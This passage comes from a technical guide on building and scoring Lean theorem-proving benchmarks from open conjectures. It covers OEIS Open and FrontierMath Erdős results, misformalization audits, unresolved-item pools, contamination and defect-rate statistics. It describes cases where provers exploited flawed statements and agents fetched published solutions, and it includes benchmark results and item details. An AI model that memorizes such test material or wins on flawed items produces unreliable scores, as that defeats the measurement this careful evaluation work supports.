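| Claude Fable 5 | Random 100 | $200 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Random 100 | $200 | 29% |

The comparison with AlphaProof Nexus is slightly uneven. AlphaProof Nexus used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was two to three months older than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It also had to prove that each Lean definition gives the right first few terms of the sequence before attempting the conjecture. Its developers counted only conjectures that a manual review found to be correctly translated and previously unproved, while Adamczewski counted everything that passed the checker. These differences probably explain some of the gap, but a threefold gap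 is large. Neither a more elaborate agent nor a library of 476,000 mathematics papers raised the other models' scores on the 100-item subset.

Claude Opus 4.8 spent an average of $10 on each conjecture it resolved. This average excludes the 345 conjectures it did not resolve. If each of those used its full $50 budget, the whole run cost about $18,700, or $127 per resolved conjecture.

The share of conjectures resolved rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau up to $200. If the trend continued, raising the limit from $200 to $2,000 per conjecture would raise the best score from 44% to about 54%. The extra spending on the 56 unresolved conjectures could reach $100,000, or about $10,000 for each additional one resolved. The trend is approximate, partly because the models were told their budgets and may have adjusted their spending to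 fit.

On the 100-item subset, roughly half of the resolutions were disproofs. A test that accepted only proofs would have lost about half of its solvable items without the builder knowing which. Disproofs were less common among the most expensive resolutions. Of the first 23 in Adamczewski's cost-ordered list, which cost between $27 and $130, 17 are proofs and 6 are disproofs.

The conjectures are also less varied than one might expect from their number, because Zhi-Wei Sun posed 37% of them. The design effect described in the discussion of duplicates therefore applies here too.

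### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős, from September 2026, uses the same format for much harder problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Paul Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 that were still open. He looked for problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if it came from a person. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* had already written 50 of the 68 Lean statements. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them.

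Each system made one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two problems (3%), one by proof and one by disproof. The other four systems, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and its successor, 5.1), resolved none. GPT-6 Astra also disproved a third problem in this run, but at a cost of $405, so it didn't count. (OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, and the test software had assumed prices that were about half the real ones.)

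Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets. These are its results over all attempts:

| Problem | Verdict | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

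A score of 2 out of 68 against 0 is weak evidence that one system is better than another. If two equally good systems resolved two problems between them, a given one of them would resolve both about a quarter of the time. The repeated attempts are stronger evidence. After its first successes on problems 74 and 126, GPT-6 Astra solved them again in all eight further attempts, each costing less than $300. The other four systems had each failed on both problems, a total of eight failures.

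Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of the OEIS Open subset with $200 per conjecture, but none of the Erdős problems with $300. GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 43% of the OEIS Open subset and none of the Erdős problems. All of these problems were open, but most of the OEIS conjectures have probably received little attention, whereas mathematicians have worked on most of the Erdős problems for decades. Nobody has worked on a newly generated conjecture, so OEIS Open is the better guide to how systems might perform on a generated set, though its conjectures at least interested the people who posed them.

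Selection also matters within the Erdős problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues had earlier run AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős statements then available in Lean, and it resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that these nine statements belong to seven problems, of which only four were unambiguously resolved. The other resolved statements covered only a part or variant of a problem, or one reading of an ambiguous question.

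By October 29, 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems, according to the benchmark page of Epoch AI, the research organization that runs it. Many of the solutions came from an October release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. Only solutions from official benchmark runs, such as GPT-6 Astra's first solutions to problems 74 and 126, count towards a system's score. The solutions from outside those runs show that a score of 3% described what one $300 attempt could achieve at the time, and that AI could solve many of the problems.

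Published solutions can also enter the training data of later models. The solutions to OEIS Open are public, and *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026) directs OEIS contributors to the Lean proof files.

### Disproofs by computation

Many of the disproofs in OEIS Open consist of a single counterexample and a long calculation. Sun conjectured that a certain count equals 1 only for n = 1, 4 and 6, and Claude refuted this by showing that the count is also 1 for n = 51,156. Five of the six most expensive disproofs use a counterexample between about 50,000 and 551,000, and the sixth uses a specific finite group.

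A solver can often find such a number with an ordinary program. Certifying it without `native_decide` is harder. In Sun's case, the Lean proof had to establish that a fast method for listing primes is correct. That takes skill, but it is closer to software verification than to finding a new mathematical argument, so a test with many such items will favour systems that are good at verification.

Separating disproofs from proofs does not fully isolate this skill, because some proofs are also mostly calculation, such as one that checked six terms of a sequence by computer, and some disproofs need a general argument. For example, the conjecture in Erdős problem 74 is that however slowly a function f(n) grows to infinity, some graph needs infinitely many colours even though the subgraph on any n of its vertices can be made bipartite by removing at most f(n) edges. GPT-6 Astra refuted it by finding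 one such function and proving that every graph meeting the edge-removal condition for that function needs at most three colours.

The builder can give each item two labels. The first records whether the solution was a proof or a disproof. The second records whether an ordinary search outside Lean finds a counterexample within, say, an hour. The builder should then report scores with and without the items on which the search succeeds.

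### Results that earn no credit

**Reductions to famous problems.** Mathematicians often consider a question closed for now if someone shows that it implies a famous open problem, such as the Collatz conjecture. Such a result scores zero in both benchmarks. One remedy is to make the implication a separate item. One of Sun's conjectures in OEIS Open happens to be such an item. It states that a certain pattern in the primes would imply Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A model proved the implication for $4. The builder should retire such an item if someone refutes the premise, since a false premise implies anything.

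**Proofs that are too long to formalize.** A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while writing it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme case. An OpenAI model's solution to Erdős's unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it needed a deep theorem that Mathlib lacked. The same can happen with a generated conjecture, since its proof may need a theorem that Mathlib lacks even if its statement uses only Mathlib's definitions.

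A statement that is independent of Lean's axioms can be neither proved nor disproved in Lean, so nobody can solve an item that uses one. The chromatic number of the plane may be an example, since Adamczewski and Bloom note that its value could be independent of the usual axioms of set theory. Such an item lowers every solver's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking.

The format does not protect against misformalization either, although this matters only for translated conjectures. One item in OEIS Open was meant to be the conjecture that a sequence matches another one printed in a paper. The Lean version defined the second sequence as a copy of the first, and a model "proved" the match for $3. The test of the first few terms could not catch this, because it checks the definition of the sequence, not the conjecture about it.

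Different readings of an ambiguous source can even get opposite verdicts. Part of Erdős problem 741 mentions the "density" of a set without saying which kind. AlphaProof Nexus disproved the version with exact density and proved the version with upper density, while the version with lower density remains open. If these were three generated conjectures, all would be sound and two would count as resolved.

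## Keeping unresolved statements as items that resolve later

The best system in the OEIS Open tests left more than half of the conjectures it tried unresolved. A builder can keep such items in a pool and let later provers try them again. The pool needs to record each item's status, its library version and whether it has appeared in training data, because all three can change over time.

### The life of one item

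This invented record follows one generated conjecture.

| Date | Event | Status afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The statement passes every filter. The builder stores its text, generator, Lean version and Mathlib commit. | Unresolved |
| March 3 | Prover A makes 32 attempts at the statement and 32 at its negation, for $20 in total. | Unresolved |
| June 1 | The pool moves to a newer Mathlib. The statement compiles, and the tactic portfolio still fails. | Unresolved |
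| July 9 | Prover B refutes the statement for $3. | Refuted, awaiting inspection |
| July 10 | A reviewer finds that the counterexample depends on 1/0 = 0. | Refuted, with a note about the default value |
| July 10 | The builder adds the missing condition and enters the result as a new item. | New item: unresolved |

The log needs to include the failed attempts and the compute each one used. Otherwise, "unresolved" could mean one attempt or ten thousand, and the builder could not use the item in the censored compute estimates described earlier. The builder should never edit an item in place, because earlier attempts are not evidence about the changed statement.

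A status also needs a date. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collects 12,151 records of research problems and labels only 51% of them "open" and another 46% "unassessed", mostly because the source lists do not give a current status. Even "open" means only that the source described the problem that way on the recorded date. For a generated conjecture, the builder should also record the date of the last literature search, if there was one.

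### Formal Conjectures and its snapshots

The November 2026 paper on *Formal Conjectures* describes a pool of 7,559 Lean statements, most based on human-written mathematics. Problems posed by Paul Erdős account for 3,424 of the statements.

| Category | Statements |
|---|---|
| Open research problems | 1,642 |
| Solved research problems | 2,923 |
| Tests of definitions | 2,144 |
| Basic facts about new definitions | 608 |
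| Textbook problems | 242 |

"Solved" here means that experts accept a solution, which need not be in Lean. Only 1,234 of the solved research problems (42%) have a known formal proof. The tests, nearly all of which have proofs, check whether definitions behave as intended. If a prover refutes an easy case that mathematicians know to be true, a definition is probably wrong.

The pool changes constantly, so its maintainers also publish frozen snapshots. Each snapshot's name, such as `bench-v1-lean4.27.0`, gives the versions of the problem set and of Lean. Corrections go only into the next problem-set version. The maintainers also drew two sets of 100 statements uniformly at random, one from the open problems and one from everything else. Later versions keep the same statements in each set but may correct their text, so anyone who publishes a score should state both the set and the snapshot.

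Pairs of versions can also show how a Lean upgrade affects difficulty. Reservoir (2026), an index of Lean packages, lists two versions of the repository from August 23, 2026, about two hours apart, one using Lean 4.32.2 and the other 4.33.1. If the statements in such a pair are identical, running the same tactics on both would show which items became easier because of the upgrade alone.

Statements that enter the pool before anyone solves them can also help confirm later results. In July 2026 a mathematician announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial maps. A formal proof confirmed the counterexample using the repository's existing statement of the conjecture, which nobody could have written to suit the result.

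### What happened to 100 open problems

Since the first snapshot, the maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* have moved 17 of the 100 problems in the random open set to "solved":

- 13 have a formal proof.
- 1 follows from a newly resolved related conjecture.
- 3 turned out to have been settled in the literature already.

The set is a random sample, so this suggests that about 11% to 26% of all the open problems in that snapshot would have changed category (95% interval). The true share may be lower if the frozen set attracted more attention than the rest of the pool. In a pool that records only checked proofs, the last four items would stay unresolved until someone formalized their solutions.

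The three mislabelled problems are not unusual. Khaitan and colleagues found that 5 of the 97 conjectures their model listed as open already had published solutions. The rate for machine-invented conjectures could be much higher, because they have no name or citation to search for. Of the 100 top-ranked conjectures from *AutoGraphForge*, for example, 49 were rediscoveries. A rediscovered result can still be a usable Lean task, but the builder should not present it as new mathematics.

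### What surprising proofs reveal

A Lean proof of an open problem may settle a mistaken version of it, so the maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* inspect every such result by hand. AlphaProof and other provers regularly attempt proofs and disproofs across the repository, and most of their successes turn out to expose misformalizations. One faulty definition was supposed to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd:

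```lean
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)            -- original
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)  -- corrected
```

In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every natural number, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. So no polynomial satisfies the original condition, and any theorem that assumes it is vacuously true. A prover can prove such a theorem in a few lines, and the short proof of a supposedly hard problem then leads a reviewer to the mistake.

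Contributors have corrected 291 misformalizations so far:

| Type | What went wrong | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | Lean read the text differently from what its author meant, for example because of misplaced parentheses | 9 (3%) |
| Semantic | The author overlooked how Lean represents something, for example that its natural numbers include 0 | 103 (35%) |
| Misrepresentation | The translation dropped a hypothesis or changed a quantifier | 140 (48%) |
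| Implicit convention | The source left out a condition that experts take for granted, such as "for large enough N" | 23 (8%) |
| Reporting | The problem changed as later papers repeated it | 15 (5%) |
| Mathematical | The source itself contained an error | 1 (0.3%) |

These counts are not error rates, since they cover only the mistakes that someone noticed and fixed.

A low proof cost is a useful warning sign. On a mailing list for integer-sequence enthusiasts, Adamczewski recommended scepticism about any OEIS conjecture that a model settles for less than $5. Readers had found two bad disproofs, one costing under $1 that concerned the wrong sequence and one costing about $1 that used n = 0, although the source required positive n. The threshold should only trigger a review, because some correct results are cheap too. It will go out of date as prices fall, so a builder might instead review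 the cheapest tenth of each run's resolutions.

After correcting a statement, the builder should first try the old proof on the new version. The Lean version of Erdős problem 124 contained an unintended hypothesis, but the AI-written proof never used it, so the proof still worked without it. When "density" in Erdős problem 125 turned out to be ambiguous, Tsoukalas and colleagues had to run their agent again on the corrected statement, and it succeeded.

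A machine-invented conjecture has no source, so the last four types in the table, which make up 179 of the 291 corrections (62%), do not apply to it. The first two types can still make it vacuous or dependent on a default value, so the reviewer checks whether the proof relies on either flaw. If it does, the item is still proved or refuted, but the builder may want to retire it and enter a repaired version.

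*Formal Conjectures* includes 63 research statements from *Written on the Wall II*, a list of conjectures generated by the program Graffiti.pc, and nine of the 63 are still open. Such conjectures can take decades to resolve. An earlier program, Graffiti, produced one in 1996 about the number of leaves in a graph's spanning trees, and the agent of Tsoukalas and colleagues proved it some 30 years later.

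### LeanFrontier's rules for machine-generated conjectures

LeanFrontier is an open Lean library of machine-generated mathematics that accepts conjectures as well as theorems. A conjecture enters as the definition of a proposition, which asserts nothing and so needs no `sorry`:

```lean
def SquarePlusOne : Prop := ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ n > N, Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + 1)

-- A later submission resolves it with a real proof here:
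theorem squarePlusOne_holds : SquarePlusOne := by sorry
```

The library applies these rules automatically:

1. **Duplicates.** A program computes a fingerprint of the proposition and rejects the conjecture if it restates a Mathlib theorem. Changing the conjecture's name does not help.
2. **Triviality.** Tactics with limited resources try to prove the conjecture and its negation. If either attempt succeeds, the library rejects the conjecture.
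3. **Quota.** The number of unresolved conjectures a contributor may hold depends on how many theorems the library has accepted from that contributor. Every definition of a proposition without parameters counts, even if the contributor does not call it a conjecture.
4. **Resolution.** A later theorem proves the conjecture by name. The submission must leave the original definition in place.

Every week the project checks for a new Mathlib release. It upgrades only if the whole library still compiles, passes the kernel and contains no new exact duplicates of Mathlib.

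The library accepts statements without anyone reading the mathematics. This is reasonable for proved theorems, since the kernel has checked them, but a conjecture with a well-hidden contradiction in its hypotheses could get through, as could a reworded duplicate. A test builder would need to add the filters for vacuity, default values and near-duplicates.

The quota discourages contributors from flooding the library, but may also favour easy conjectures. Suppose a contributor may hold two unresolved conjectures per accepted theorem, so that ten accepted theorems give a limit of 20. Proving one of the 20 frees a place and raises the limit by two, while a hard conjecture occupies its place indefinitely. A test builder looking for hard items could cap the number of statements per generator instead.

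The fourth rule mentions only proofs. A test pool also needs to accept a theorem of type `¬ SquarePlusOne` as a resolution, or refuted conjectures would stay on the unresolved list.

### Scoring while the truth is unknown

Suppose a system resolves *R* of the *N* items in a pool, and *S* of the items are solvable, meaning that an acceptable proof or disproof exists. The builder does not know *S*, but *S* is at most *N*, so *R*/*N* is a lower bound on *R*/*S*, the share of solvable items that the system resolved.

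*R*/*S* also has an upper bound. If all systems together have resolved *K* items, at least *K* are solvable, so *R*/*S* is at most *R*/*K*. On OEIS Open, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of 492 conjectures, and Adamczewski reports that all of his runs together resolved 160. Claude Opus 4.8 therefore resolved between 30% and 92% of the solvable items. The true share is probably near 30%, because disproofs count as resolutions and few claims about integers are likely to be independent of Lean's axioms. In a test that accepts only proofs, false statements would be unsolvable, which would put the true share further above the lower bound.

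Systems can still be compared on the same pool. If one system resolves 60 items and another resolves 40, the first has resolved 1.5 times as many, whatever *S* is. Defective items that are easy for every system can distort this ratio. If both systems also resolve the same 20 defective items, the counts become 80 and 60 and the ratio falls to 1.33, but the systems' ranking and the difference of 20 stay the same. Similarly, Adamczewski says that misformalized items are unlikely to favour one model strongly. Scores from different pools are not comparable in this way. For example, resolving 25% of a pool where half the items are solvable is better than resolving 30% of one where nearly all are.

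The score also depends on which items are counted. Before the exclusions described earlier, Khaitan and colleagues' result was 13 out of 100 instead of 9 out of 87. The extra four are two conjectures that the model solved while drawing up the list, before it gave its forecasts, and the two that it solved only in a misstated form. If the conjectures had been machine-invented, the misstated two would also count, making the score 11 out of 89.

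A score of zero is the hardest to interpret, because the system may be too weak or the items may be impossible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus all scored zero on the random open set of *Formal Conjectures* in runs with modest budgets. They could write Lean proofs, since they proved between 22% and 66% of the companion set of non-open statements. Thirteen formal proofs for the open set appeared later, so not all of its items were impossible. A builder can make the same check by including items whose proofs are known but private.

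### When solutions enter the training data

Once an item's proof is public, the item can become a test of memory or search. Yao and colleagues tested seven AI agents on 40 recently solved problems, mostly posed by people. No agent solved more than 7 without internet access, while the best solved 27 with it. In 167 of the 181 successful attempts with internet access, the agent had fetched a published solution. On Erdős problem 152, agents failed in all 28 attempts without live internet access and succeeded in 11 of 14 with it.

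The usual precaution is to exclude items resolved before a model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Yao and colleagues also exclude problems that models from the same developer solved, because the developer may have the solution before it is published. With a cutoff at the end of June 2026, these two rules leave 15 of the 40 problems for OpenAI's models and 30 for Anthropic's. Only 13 are eligible for both, too few for a precise comparison. The test environment can leak answers too. At least 35 of the original problem files record the answer to a solved problem, so the researchers kept those files from the agents.

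Adamczewski suggests removing every conjecture resolved before a new model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. This is unfair to the models that produced those resolutions. If a future model's training data includes the solutions to all 160 settled OEIS conjectures, 332 remain. Claude Opus 4.8's logged score on those 332 is zero because the rule removes every conjecture it resolved. It would probably resolve a few in a fresh run, but it would still be at a disadvantage, like a prover tested on the conjectures left after filtering out those it could prove.

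Machine-invented conjectures offer a better solution because they are so easy to produce. For each comparison, the builder can generate a new batch with the same generator and filters and run the old and new models on it at the same time, as long as the old models are still available. The builder can also keep part of the pool private, including any proofs found, but the developer of a model that resolves a private item may still have a record of the solution.

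### Items that never resolve

The builder can keep these items, retire them after a stated budget, or replace them with special cases. Suppose systems A and B resolve 60 and 40 of 200 items, and 100 other items remain unresolved after the budget is used up. A stronger system, C, later resolves the same 60 items as A and 30 of those 100.

| Choice | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all 200 items | 30% | 20% | 45% |
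| Retire the 100 items | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Replace them with 100 special cases, of which A, B and C resolve 50, 40 and 60 | 55% | 40% | 60% |

Keeping unresolved statements makes scores comparable over time and leaves room for better systems to score higher, but it is expensive. At $50 per statement, a system that fails on all 100 adds $5,000 to the cost of each run.

**Retiring** them saves that money, but it doubles the scores of A and B although neither has improved, and it hides C's advantage over A. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the 492 OEIS conjectures at $50 per conjecture, and Adamczewski expects the best models to resolve about 216 at $200, so retiring everything left over at $50 would lose dozens of resolvable items.

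A compromise is to run each new system on a random fifth of the retired items and count each success five times. C would resolve about 6 of the 20 sampled items, which gives an estimated score of (60 + 5 × 6) / 200, or 45%, the same as on the full pool. The builder should set the retirement budget for both proofs and disproofs in advance and keep the retired items on file.

Replacing items with special cases also raises the scores, so the changed set should count as a new test. It is better to keep the original items and list the special cases separately. For example, the Hadamard conjecture is that a Hadamard matrix exists for every size divisible by 4. Such a matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. *Formal Conjectures* suggests stating the general conjecture alongside the solved cases, up to size 664, and the first open case,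 668. Proving the general conjecture would also prove the case of 668, and refuting that case would refute the general conjecture. If both count as full items, one argument can earn credit twice.

Some problems allow progress without a final answer. *SqueezeBench* (2026) keeps the best proved lower and upper bounds and replaces a bound when someone proves a better one in Lean. One of its problems asks for the shortest ruler with n marks at whole-number positions where all distances between marks are different. There are n(n − 1)/2 distances, so the ruler must be at least that long, which gives the starting lower bound. Eight later versions of this bound differ from one another only in lower-order terms, which matter little when n is large. A test that rewards such improvements needs a rule for how large an improvement earns credit, and its score cannot be compared with a share of items resolved.

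## Auditing the finished set and reporting scores on it

The example below follows 10,000 generated statements through the filtering, prover runs and record-keeping described so far, to the release of a test set and the publication of a score on it. Some of the rates come from a real pipeline, and the rest are assumptions.

### From 10,000 statements to 2,000 items

| Stage | Statements | Basis |
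|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 10,000 | Chosen for the example |
| Compile | 8,910 | Observed rate |
| Pass the `exact?` novelty check | 3,361 | Observed rate |
| Survive `aesop` | 3,073 | Observed rate |
| Survive more tactics and the vacuity tests | 2,000 | Assumed |
| True | 1,000 | Assumed |
| Proved | 600 | Assumes a prover proves 60% of the true ones |
| Refuted | 800 | Assumes it refutes 80% of the false ones |
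| Unresolved | 600 | Follows from the assumptions |
| Unresolved and true | 400 | Follows from the assumptions |

The observed rates come from Onda and colleagues, who used OpenAI's o3 and Lean 4.18. A newer generator or other seed files would give different rates. The example assumes that 30% of the 2,000 statements get a proof, which is at least plausible, since their small prover proved 24% of 192 conjectures about topology.

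In a real run, the builder would observe every count except the two that concern truth, 1,000 and 400. As shown earlier, proofs and refutations only establish that between 600 and 1,200 statements are true. A release should therefore report the observed counts as facts and any figure for how many statements are true as an estimate.

### A calibrated set and an unresolved pool

The builder knows the verdict and approximate difficulty of the 1,400 statements with a checked proof or disproof, so these can supply a calibrated set. The set might contain 300 proved and 300 refuted statements, spread over the ranges of measured pass rate. Because 57% of the 1,400 are false, a solver that always tried a disproof first would have an advantage if the numbers weren't equal. The other 800 statements can stay private and replace items whose solutions leak.

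A calibrated set includes items that weaker provers can solve, and it can also be used to test the grader. The grader must accept the stored proofs and must never accept a proof of a refuted item. In the OpenFrontiers benchmark, Yao and colleagues freeze an item and review its statement if a submission proves the opposite of the reference answer.

The 600 unresolved items form a separate pool with its own score. Combining them with the calibrated set would make the total score depend mainly on how many easy items the builder included. The calibrated set gives an inflated score to the prover that sorted the statements, because that prover has already solved every item in it.

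### How many items to audit

The task accepts disproofs, so a false statement is not a defect. The auditor looks for hidden contradictions in the hypotheses, conclusions that depend on a default value such as 1/0 = 0, padding, and statements that closely match one in Mathlib or another item.

Suppose the auditor checks 60 randomly chosen items and finds no defects. The formula used earlier for a run of failed proof attempts gives a 95% upper bound of 4.9% on the defect rate, so as many as 29 items in a pool of 600 could still be defective. The bound rises quickly if the auditor finds anything:

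| Defects found in 60 items | 95% upper bound on the defect rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 10.1% |
| 3 | 12.4% |

Lowering the upper bound on the defect rate to 2% requires checking 149 items and finding no defects. The usual formula for error bars does not work here, because a sample with no defects has a standard error of zero, implying that the whole set is free of defects. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such formulas for samples of fewer than a few hundred items.

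The auditor should draw the 60 items individually from the whole list. Reading 20 items from each of three seed files takes less effort, because items from the same file share definitions, but the auditor learns little about the other files.

Each group needs its own sample because defects are unlikely to be spread evenly. A statement with a subtle contradiction may end up among the proved items if the prover found the contradiction and among the unresolved ones if it did not. A sample of 60 from all 2,000 items would contain about 18 unresolved ones, and even if none of those 18 had defects, the defect rate among unresolved items could still be as high as 15%. Sampling 60 from each of the three groups requires 180 checks. If a group's sample has no defects, its defect rate is at most 4.9% with 95% confidence. For 95% confidence in all three bounds at once, each bound rises to 6.6%.

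To estimate the overall rate, the builder weights each group by its size. If the auditor finds no defects among 60 proved items, one among 60 refuted items and six among 60 unresolved ones, the estimate is

(600 × 0 + 800 × 1/60 + 600 × 6/60) / 2,000 = 3.7%

The unresolved pool alone has an estimated rate of 10%, which is the number that matters for scores on it.

### Auditors miss defects

These bounds assume that the auditor recognizes every defect in the sample, but evidence from human mathematics suggests that even careful reviewers miss some. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) formalized the main results of 50 recent papers by hand over ten months, and their team reviewed every statement in depth. They then ran three AI audits, two with Claude Fable 5 and one with GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, which found mistakes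 in 11 of the formalizations. In seven other cases, the original paper had omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. For instance, one theorem bounds a positive number by a multiple of log ℓ, which fails when ℓ = 1 because log ℓ is then 0.

The defect rate was at least 22%, or 36% counting the papers' own omissions. The human review found no defects in 50 items, so someone who trusted it would have concluded that the rate was below 5.8%. Besides careful reading, the prompt for the AI audits suggested testing special cases and looking for a simple proof or disproof, either of which would point to a misformalization.

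AI reviewers also miss errors. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) studied machine translations of textbook theorems. Its two-stage review, which began with Claude Opus 5.5, missed about one in six of the errors that people had confirmed. A majority of the human reviewers had also accepted at least three translations that Lean showed to be unfaithful.

A builder can measure an auditor's miss rate by planting known defects in the sample without marking them. If the auditor finds 15 of 20 planted defects, dividing the 4.9% bound by 0.75 gives a rough corrected bound of 6.5%. Statements that the vacuity filter removed are a convenient source, but they are probably easier to spot than defects that got past it, so the corrected bound may still be too low.

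### Two published audits

*Formal Conjectures* checked all 100 statements in its frozen set of non-open problems after the set's release, combining contributors' earlier corrections with manual and AI-assisted checks. At least 14 were unfaithful to their human sources. Four of these are unprovable, so a score that counts only proofs cannot exceed 96%, and three are weaker than their sources, which could inflate the score.

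The flawed statements change current scores only slightly. Claude Opus 5 with tools proved 68 of the 100 statements. Without the four unprovable and three weakened statements, its score is between 65 and 68 out of 93 (70% to 73%), depending on how many of the weakened statements it proved. The unprovable statements limit the maximum score to 96 out of 100, which will matter more for stronger systems.

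The 100 statements are also a random sample of all the non-open statements in that snapshot. If the audit found every fault, between about 8% and 22% of the snapshot's non-open statements were unfaithful, and between 1% and 10% were unprovable. AlphaProof reported no disproofs in any of its runs on the set, so those runs did not expose the four unprovable statements.

Yao and colleagues audited the 200 statements in OpenFrontiers before releasing them in October 2026. These too are problems posed by people, of which 110 were recently solved and 90 were open. The audit had two parts:

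- **Automatic probes.** `decide`, `simp`, `omega` and `aesop` tried to settle each statement. For yes-or-no questions, they tried both answers. They settled none of the 200.
- **Paired AI reviewers.** One compared the Lean statement with its source clause by clause. The other looked for loopholes that would allow a cheap proof or refutation.

Twenty-two statements were then repaired, two of them twice. At the end, both reviewers passed 139 statements, only one reported a minor problem with 38, and both reported minor problems with 23. Neither reported a problem that had to be fixed.

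The probes are a weak test for research problems, and the four tactics do not include `grind`. The paired review is more informative, but Yao and colleagues do not report how many planted or known errors the reviewers would have caught. The evidence is stronger for 50 of the solved problems. For each of these, they either obtained a Lean proof of the statement with its correct answer filled in or recomputed an exact certificate, such as a counterexample. These checks show that the 50 statements can be resolved as intended.

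The first reviewer has no source to compare a generated conjecture with. The second reviewer's job does not change, and a builder could use several models for it. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) describes a similar check on theoretical computer science problems, with separate votes on consistency with the source and on loopholes. Each vote uses three copies of GPT-5.5 and three of Opus 4.8, and a statement passes only if at least two copies of each model approve it.

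Such voting helps less when the copies make the same errors. Suppose each copy misses a given loophole 30% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least two of one model's three copies miss it is 22%, and the probability that this happens with both models is 4.7%. If all six copies miss the same loopholes, the probability stays at 30%.

### Reading a score of 15%

Suppose a model resolves 90 of the 600 unresolved items, 70 by proof and 20 by disproof, with one run per item and a limit of $50. Its score is 15%, meaning that within that budget it produced a checked verdict on 15% of the statements that passed these filters and that the filtering prover failed to settle.

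*Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the standard error of such a score as

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 600) = 1.5 percentage points

and the 95% interval as 1.96 times that on either side, or about 12% to 18%. The interval describes how the score might vary over other batches of 600 from the same generator and filters. A reader who cares only about these 600 items needs a different figure, the variation between repeated runs, which a single run cannot supply.

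The interval also assumes that the items are independent. At the rate of Onda and colleagues, 10,000 raw statements come from about 33 seed files, so the pool has about 18 items per file. The design effect introduced earlier widens the margin as follows:

| Correlation within a seed file | Margin around 15% |
|---|---|
| 0 | ±2.9 points |
| 0.1 | ±4.7 points |
| 0.5 | ±8.8 points |

The builder can calculate a clustered standard error from the results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that the clustered standard error on a reading test was three times as large as the simple one. With only 33 files, even the clustered estimate is unreliable. Taking 20 statements from each of 500 files would be better, because it leaves about one unresolved item per file and nearly removes the problem.

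The score is not evidence that the model is better than the filtering prover, which scores zero because the set excludes the items it resolved. Suppose a fresh run of that prover resolves 60 items, 40 of which the model also resolved. The model then leads by 5 points, with a margin of ±3.7 points if the two scores are treated as independent. Comparing the systems item by item uses only the 50 items that the model alone resolved and the 20 that the prover alone resolved, and it narrows the margin to ±2.7 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends this paired comparison whenever two models have attempted the same items.

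The model's 15% success rate applies only to the 600 unsettled statements, of which it resolved 90. Suppose it also attempts a random 200 of the 1,400 settled statements and resolves 190, or 95%. Weighting the two groups by size gives an estimated success rate of (0.95 × 1,400 + 90) / 2,000, or 71%, on all the statements that passed the filters. A report that quotes either percentage should state which group it covers.

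The 510 unresolved items may be hard, defective or, in rare cases, independent of Lean's axioms. If the audit estimated the pool's defect rate at 10%, about 60 of the 600 items would be defective, and the model may have resolved some of them because of the defect. A reviewer should therefore read the 90 solutions, starting with those that took the least compute. If 12 of them depend on a defect, the builder can report 78 sound resolutions beside the original 90.

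### What to publish with the set

| Entry | Details |
|---|---|
| Generator | Model and version, prompt, settings, seed files, dates |
| Environment | Lean version, Mathlib commit, imports and options |
| Filters | Order, tactics, time and memory limits, rules for duplicates |
| Counts | Statements entering and leaving every stage |
| Filtering provers | Versions, tools, attempts and budget for proofs and for disproofs |
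| Selection | Rule for choosing items and each item's probability of inclusion |
| Items | Exact text, seed file, status and date of the last attempt |
| Audit | Definition of a defect, sample size and defects found in each group, planted defects found |
| Grading | Checker and version, permitted axioms, budget and network access |
| Changes | Version number and a log of corrected, retired and resolved items |

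Audit results should include the number of statements, not only percentages, so that readers can calculate their own confidence intervals. Browning and colleagues published the full prompt for their AI audits, which lets others repeat the audits with newer models.

A version number is useful only if papers cite it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list several widely used versions of miniF2F and note that papers often do not say which one they used, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

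The builder should also keep every accepted proof, privately if necessary. Before version 4.20, a bug in Lean let the tactic `apply?` report success without a kernel-checked proof. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. If someone finds a similar bug, the builder can run a corrected checker on the stored proofs and revise the scores without repeating the evaluation.
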